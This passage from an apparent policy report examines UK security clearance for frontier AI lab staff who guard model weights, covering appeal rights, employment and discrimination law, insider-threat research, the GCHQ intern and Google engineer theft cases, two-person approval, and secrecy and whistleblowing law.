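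In *SVAP The Role and Jurisdiction of the Panel* (2024), the panel explains that it tests a refusal in two stages. Suppose a department refused an engineer SC because it believed he had hidden payments from a foreign company. The panel would first ask whether there was "reasonably credible evidence" that he had received and concealed the payments. This is a lower standard than proof on the balance of probabilities, although a more serious allegation needs stronger evidence. If the evidence met that standard, the panel would leave the department to judge how much risk the payments and their concealment created. It would object only if no reasonable person could have reached that judgement, or if the department had considered the wrong material. An engineer therefore has a fair chance of correcting a factual mistake, but little chance of persuading the panel that the department was too cautious.

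Sir Adrian Fulford, the panel's chair, was one of the two judges who signed that document, and the government later chose him to review the whole vetting system. His review might also clarify what an internal appeal can achieve if a department has to follow the recommendation that the engineer is appealing against. The government created this difficulty in April 2026, when it suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV's recommendations.

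Not everyone at a lab could appeal. The table applies the published rules to four possible cases.

| Lab employee | Internal appeal | Appeals panel |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a Home Office contract | Yes | Yes |
| Works on a contract for the NCSC, part of GCHQ | Separate arrangements | No; may complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
| Has applied for a job and has no offer | No | No |
| Guards weights under a future voluntary agreement | Unclear | Unclear |

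It is unclear whether a recruit with a conditional offer could appeal against a refusal. UKSV's guidance denies an internal appeal only to applicants without an offer, but the panel's terms of reference exclude "candidates for recruitment or employment" without mentioning offers. The most important gap concerns the weight custodians, who would be neither employees nor contractors of the department under the sort of voluntary agreement it might sign with a lab. The agreement would need to give them a right of appeal, because a refusal could end a career that had never involved government work.

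Anyone can ask the High Court for judicial review, normally after trying every other way to challenge the decision. The court can quash an unlawful or unreasonable decision and send it back, but it does not itself grant the clearance.

### Whether the lab can move or dismiss the employee

Someone refused clearance cannot do work that requires it, but the lab decides whether to keep employing them. The appeals panel takes no part in that decision. The lab could move them to public products or to research that gives no access to protected weights. A lab of 600 people would usually have such a job, but a start-up with one defence contract might not.

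If the lab dismissed the engineer instead, ordinary unfair dismissal law would apply. The lab would need a fair reason and would have to act reasonably, which normally includes looking for another role for the engineer. Its case would be stronger if the employment contract made clearance a condition of the job. Employees currently need two years' service to bring most such claims, but the requirement is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

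Under the Employment Tribunals Act 1996, a tribunal must reject an unfair dismissal claim if the employer shows that it acted to safeguard national security. A lab that dismissed an engineer after a clearance refusal could try to rely on this. But taking away the engineer's access would already have removed the danger, so the lab might struggle to show that it dismissed the engineer for national security rather than convenience.

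### Discrimination

The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality and national origin as part of race. A lab that refused to consider any Chinese citizen as a weight custodian would be discriminating directly. A rule that custodians must have lived in Britain for ten years would apply to everyone, but it would exclude far more foreign than British applicants. It would be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the lab could show that it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

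The Act allows proportionate steps to safeguard national security. It also lets the Crown restrict its own jobs by nationality or residence, but that provision does not cover private companies. A lab that took an engineer off a SECRET project because the department had refused clearance would have a strong defence, as it could not lawfully give the engineer the material. The defence would be much weaker if a lab chose on its own initiative to bar whole nationalities from its model weights. The lab would have to show that it was protecting national security and not just its trade secrets, and that individual checks would not have been enough.

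The same caution applies to a lab choosing which 12 of its 60 infrastructure engineers should keep access to the weights. Picking those with the longest residence would get them cleared sooner, but the lab would need evidence that the posts required clearance, and they do not until the government adopts a policy on weights.

An engineer who believes a vetting decision was discriminatory can go to an employment tribunal. So can a job applicant, even one with no right of appeal against the decision itself. The government has promised to disclose as much in these cases as national security allows. If the engineer also appeals to the panel, the tribunal will normally wait for the panel's findings before hearing the claim.

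## What clearance adds to a company's own staff checks

A frontier lab that cannot get clearances for the staff who look after its model weights can still check them itself and control what they do with the weights. A clearance would also draw on some records and powers of enquiry that only the state has.

| Risk | What a lab can do alone | What a clearance adds |
|---|---|---|
| False identity or work history | The same checks as in the BPSS | Nothing; the employer does these checks first |
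| Criminal record | Unspent convictions | Spent convictions, from CTC upwards |
| Links with foreign spies or terrorists | Public sources and sanctions lists | A search of MI5 records, from CTC upwards |
| Debt | A credit report and questions about money | Credit history at SC; a full review of finances at eSC and DV |
| Pressure through family or housemates | Very little | Possible searches of their police and MI5 records |
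| Secrets that invite blackmail | Questions that an employer can justify | A long interview about private life at DV |
| Changes after hiring | Reports from managers and colleagues; computer logs | Aftercare, which relies on many of the same people |
| Copying of the weights | Access limits, alarms and two-person approval | Nothing |

### What only the state can check

The MI5 search is probably the addition a lab would value most, but it reveals only what MI5 already knows. It would miss someone whom no foreign service had yet approached, and a clean result means less for a person who has recently moved to Britain.

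Spent convictions are less important. Applicants can normally withhold them from a private employer, so a lab might never learn that a custodian had committed fraud 15 years earlier. UKSV would learn of it but might reasonably decide that it no longer mattered.

A lab can interview its staff at length, but it must justify collecting details of their health, politics or sex lives under data protection law. Candidates also have good reason to hide a gambling debt from a future manager. They may be more open with a vetting officer, who has no say in their pay or promotion and can refuse them clearance for lying.

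### What a lab can do alone

Any lab can copy the BPSS and add a credit report and a search of public social media. It would normally ask for the candidate's consent, but someone who would lose a job offer by refusing isn't entirely free to say no, so the lab should be able to show that the post justifies each check.

Government guidance already describes much of what should follow. *Industry Personnel Security Assurance*, the Industry Security Assurance Centre's framework for companies that sponsor their own staff, recommends a register of insider risks that senior managers review at least twice a year. It also expects the security, personnel and welfare teams to work together. A lab with no cleared employees could adopt all of this. In the October speech that Koopman reported, MI5's McCallum also advised technology start-ups to "sort your cybersecurity".

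Monitoring has limits because much of it depends on staff reporting what they notice. For *Economic Espionage*, the American research organisation MITRE sent employees three messages based on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more obvious than the last. No more than 39 per cent reported them. Even so, if a foreign service approached three employees separately and each had a 39 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 77 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Aftercare has the same weakness, since UKSV also relies on people coming forward. A lab could measure the problem by running MITRE's test on its own staff.

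### Whether insiders join with bad intentions

The best-known British evidence comes from a 2013 study by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which later became the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). The study covered about 120 British cases from the public and private sectors in which people had misused their legitimate access. According to NPSA, which still quotes the study in guidance to companies, 76 per cent of the cases were self-initiated, meaning that the person saw an opportunity after getting the job, and 6 per cent were deliberate infiltration. The other 18 per cent presumably include people whom outsiders recruited after they were hired.

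These figures suggest that most known insiders had no plan to do harm when they joined, so vetting could not have uncovered one. They cannot prove that checks before employment achieve little, although they are often read that way. They necessarily leave out infiltrators who failed the checks, because those people never became insiders, and they may also miss the most skilful infiltrators, who may have escaped detection.

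Vetting might still identify people who were more likely to become insider threats later. In advice on insider risk during the pandemic, CPNI (2021) named financial gain as the most common main motive, which supports checking people's debts. It also linked insider acts to weaknesses in employers' security and management.

Personality and grievance are harder to screen for. Whitty's *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (2021) examined 99 British attacks through interviews with investigators, managers and colleagues who had known the insider. It found several routes to an attack, and its types of insider include the show-off, the addict and the career criminal as well as the disgruntled employee. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) found signs of disgruntlement in only 51 of roughly 1,100 insiders. That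 seems low given that CPNI considered disgruntlement a significant factor, and the records may have left it out.

Many insider acts follow a period of pressure or out-of-character behaviour, according to *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, a report by that country's security service, NZSIS. NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015) lists personal problems, declining work and uncertain employment among the warning signs, as well as employer failings such as ineffective grievance procedures. A line manager is better placed than UKSV to notice most of these signs, and only the company can fix its grievance procedure.

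None of this research appears to compare cleared people with similar people without clearance. Such a comparison would be difficult because cleared staff hold more valuable secrets and their employers watch them more closely. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate how many thefts vetting prevents.

### The GCHQ student

Hasaan Arshad, a computer science student, spent a year on placement at GCHQ. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Former GCHQ intern jailed for taking top secret files home* (2025) reports that on 24 August 2022, two days before the placement ended, he connected a mobile phone to his workstation, copied TOP SECRET files and took them home. Police found them on a hard drive four weeks later. Particle.news' *GCHQ Intern Sentenced to 7½ Years for Top-Secret Data Theft* (2025) puts the amount at 61.8 gigabytes. Prosecutors told the court that the breach had destroyed a counterterrorism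 tool and risked exposing 17 of his colleagues. He worked on a TOP SECRET network, so he probably held DV.

Arshad's lawyer told the court that he had wanted to finish an exciting project and hoped to work for GCHQ again, according to the BBC's *GCHQ intern who took secret data home jailed*. The judge called him "intellectually arrogant". A vetting officer looking for debts, foreign contacts or grounds for blackmail might have found nothing to worry about. Arshad also admitted making indecent images of children, but vetting could not have revealed them because he made them after the placement ended.

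The case shows that someone GCHQ trusts with TOP SECRET material can sign the Official Secrets Act and still take the files. It doesn't show how often this happens, because GCHQ employs thousands of people and very few of them end up in court. If GCHQ had blocked outside devices from connecting to the workstation, Arshad would probably have failed. The network limit of 100 kilobytes a second from the earlier example would have made the same copy take about a week over the network, but it wouldn't have slowed copying to a phone connected by cable.

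### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in California in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account about three years later. Over roughly a year he took more than 2,000 pages on the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train AI models. While doing this, he discussed a senior job at one Chinese technology company and was founding another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

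A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over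 US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding fits the most common pattern in the 2013 study, because he seems to have turned against his employer after he was hired. A check in 2019 would have been three years too early to detect this. If he had been a British employee with SC from the day he started, his first formal review might not have come until 2026 or even 2029.

A search of security service records might not have helped either. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Clearance would have required Ding to report foreign contacts and outside work, but he was hiding both from Google and would probably have hidden them from UKSV.

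Google's own controls did no better in this case. He was uploading its secrets for about a year, and raising money from investors by telling them he could copy its technology. Better monitoring might have caught him much earlier, but approval rules for model weights would not have stopped him, because he took designs and documents.

### Requiring two people to approve a transfer

Two-person approval guards against an employee who has already become disloyal, whatever the reason. No custodian can copy the model weights alone, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

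Of the insiders in the Carnegie Mellon analysis, 128 (11.5 per cent) had worked with another insider. The other 88.5 per cent had not, and might have failed under a two-person rule. That figure somewhat overstates the rule's likely effect, because some of those who stole alone would have looked for help if they had needed it.

A rough calculation shows how the rule compares with vetting. Suppose that one custodian in 1,000 would steal the weights if given the chance:

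- With ten custodians who can each act alone, the chance that at least one is a thief is about 1 per cent.
- If vetting screened out half of all potential thieves, the chance would fall to 0.5 per cent.
- If the lab required two people instead, and 11.5 per cent of thieves found an accomplice, it would fall to about 0.11 per cent.

Vetting would have to screen out nearly nine in ten potential thieves to match the two-person rule. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but any low rate would give much the same comparison.

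The calculation assumes that custodians really check each other's requests and that nobody can switch the rule off. Vetting helps most where the technical control is weakest, so a lab seeking a few clearances might do better to request them for administrators who could bypass the rule than for the custodians.

### Duties under secrecy law and duties under a clearance

The Official Secrets Act applies to people because of their position or the information they hold, whether or not they have signed it. Signing only reminds them that it applies. Clearance is separate from the Act, and the duties attached to clearance are administrative.

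| Source of the duty | Who has it | What it covers | Most serious consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Secrets Act 1989 | Crown servants, government contractors and some people who receive official information in confidence | Damaging disclosures about security, intelligence, defence, international relations or crime | Two years in prison |
| National Security Act 2023, section 1 | Anyone | Obtaining or disclosing protected information for a foreign power, for a purpose that prejudices the UK's safety or interests | Life in prison |
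| National Security Act 2023, section 2 | Anyone | Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets without authority for a foreign power | 14 years in prison |
| National Security Act 2023, section 3 | Anyone | Helping a foreign intelligence service with activities related to the UK | 14 years in prison |
| Clearance | The holder | Reporting changes in circumstances and cooperating with reviews | Loss of the clearance |

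The 1989 Act is stricter for members of the intelligence agencies and others whom a minister has formally notified. Any unauthorised disclosure they make about security or intelligence is a crime, even if it does no damage.

In the 600-person lab, the eight engineers on the SECRET system are government contractors, so the 1989 Act covers what they learn there. The six readers of threat reports may have no government contract, but the Act also covers people to whom officials entrust protected information in confidence. The Act does not cover the ten custodians of weights trained only on company data. Giving them SC would require them to tell UKSV about a new partner, but would not make them any more liable under the Act for leaking the weights.

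The 2023 Act already applies to them. Model weights are valuable and secret, so they should count as a trade secret under section 2. Prosecutors would not need to show that the government had classified the weights, but they would have to prove a link with a foreign power, and the American espionage counts against Ding failed on a similar point. A custodian who sold weights to a private company abroad might therefore not be guilty under section 2.

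Section 3 is broader in that it covers help of any kind. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Man convicted under National Security Act* describes how Howard Phillips tried to pass information about the then defence secretary to men he believed were Russian intelligence officers. He was sentenced to seven years in prison, and the prosecution did not have to prove that he held a clearance or had signed anything.

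Prosecutors charged Arshad under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 rather than either of these Acts. The offence covers unauthorised computer acts that create a significant risk of serious damage to national security. The 1989 Act is mainly about disclosure, and nothing in the prosecution's published account suggests that he gave the files to anyone. The computer offence also applies to private employees, so a custodian who took a dangerous model home could plausibly face the same charge, with or without a clearance.

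### Staff who want to warn the public

Suppose a researcher at a lab believes that a new model is dangerous and that managers are ignoring the evidence. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, the lab may not dismiss or punish employees for certain disclosures in the public interest, including those about dangers to health and safety. Employees have the widest protection if they tell their employer or a regulator, and must meet stricter conditions to be protected if they go to a newspaper. A confidentiality clause in their contract cannot remove the protection.

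The protection does not apply if the disclosure is a crime. A researcher who learned of the danger from SECRET test material could go to prison for telling a journalist, and the 1989 Act has no public interest defence. If the evidence came only from the lab's own tests, the 1989 Act would not normally apply. The 2023 Act would not either, unless the disclosure was for a foreign power.

So wider clearance would not by itself make it illegal to speak out about a private model, but a researcher who did so would have more to lose. Departments can withdraw a clearance over a lack of integrity or signs of unreliability, and a lab's managers might describe a leak in those terms when they reported it. Whistleblowing law protects people mainly against their employer, so if a department withdrew a researcher's clearance, the researcher would probably have to use the vetting appeals, which test whether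 the decision was reasonable, not whether the warning was justified.

Arshad's case does not show how the state would treat a whistleblower. Mishcon de Reya's *GCHQ ex‑intern jailed for data theft* (2025) points out that the case involved theft and not whistleblowing. A fairer test would be the case of someone who took only enough evidence to prove a real danger and showed it to a suitable authority.

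Clearance could also help an employee raise a concern. Someone with SC can discuss SECRET evidence with officials who need to know about it, while an uncleared colleague might never see the evidence at all. Any scheme for lab staff should name an official outside the sponsoring department whom staff can approach with concerns. It should also require the lab, whenever it reports someone to UKSV, to disclose whether that person has recently raised a safety complaint.

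### Who gets to work on AI

Two other objections are that residence rules would exclude some recent arrivals and that losing good candidates could weaken security. If an excellent security engineer went to California because she could not get clearance in London for two years, the model weights in London might be less safe.

The state would also gain influence over who may work on an important technology. A department could refuse a researcher without giving full reasons. This power would be modest if it covered ten custodians, but much greater if it covered all 204 people, including researchers, who could reach the weights in the earlier example. A government in dispute with a lab could delay clearances for the lab's staff, and researchers who expected to need clearance might avoid criticising ministers.

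In 1985 The Observer revealed that MI5 had secretly vetted BBC job applicants for decades. Some people had lost work there because of their political views. People applying for clearance today know about the vetting and fill in the forms themselves, and most can appeal. These are real safeguards, but the DV interview still covers general political views.

Supporters of wider clearance can reply that private companies already decide who works on frontier AI, and have no appeals panel of retired judges. If a lab quietly moved an engineer off sensitive work because of her nationality, she might find it harder to discover and challenge the reason than if a government department had refused her clearance. Supporters can also argue that a few unfair refusals might be acceptable if a stolen model could help an enemy attack hospitals or power stations. This argument is much stronger for people who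 can copy the model's weights than for everyone else at a lab.

### Risk-based checks by the labs themselves

In Just Security, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue for leaving most staff checks to the companies. They say graded checks would let American labs protect national security and keep recruiting the best researchers in the world. They compare these checks with excluding foreign staff rather than with British security clearance, but their reasoning also applies well to clearance.

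A London lab could begin its own checks immediately, because it would need no sponsor. It could check a Canadian engineer's past employers and references in Toronto without waiting for her to build up five years of British records. It could also repeat its checks every year and match them to what each person could do. In Ding's case, an annual search for outside directorships and fundraising might have been more useful than a thorough enquiry when he joined.

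A lab that finds its star researcher has undeclared links with a foreign company will be tempted to overlook them, particularly if a competitor would hire him immediately. The lab may also collect more private information about staff than it needs and use it against them for reasons unrelated to security. An outside auditor could reduce both problems but could not provide access to MI5's records, which remains the best argument for involving the state.

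The evidence favours putting the company's controls first. A lab should cut the number of people who can reach the weights, require two of them for every transfer and watch for unusual copying, because these measures work against people who become a threat after they join. A government check would be worth having for the few whose access the lab could not remove. For them, SC would probably give most of the benefit without the three-hour interview, because it includes the MI5 search and a check on debts.
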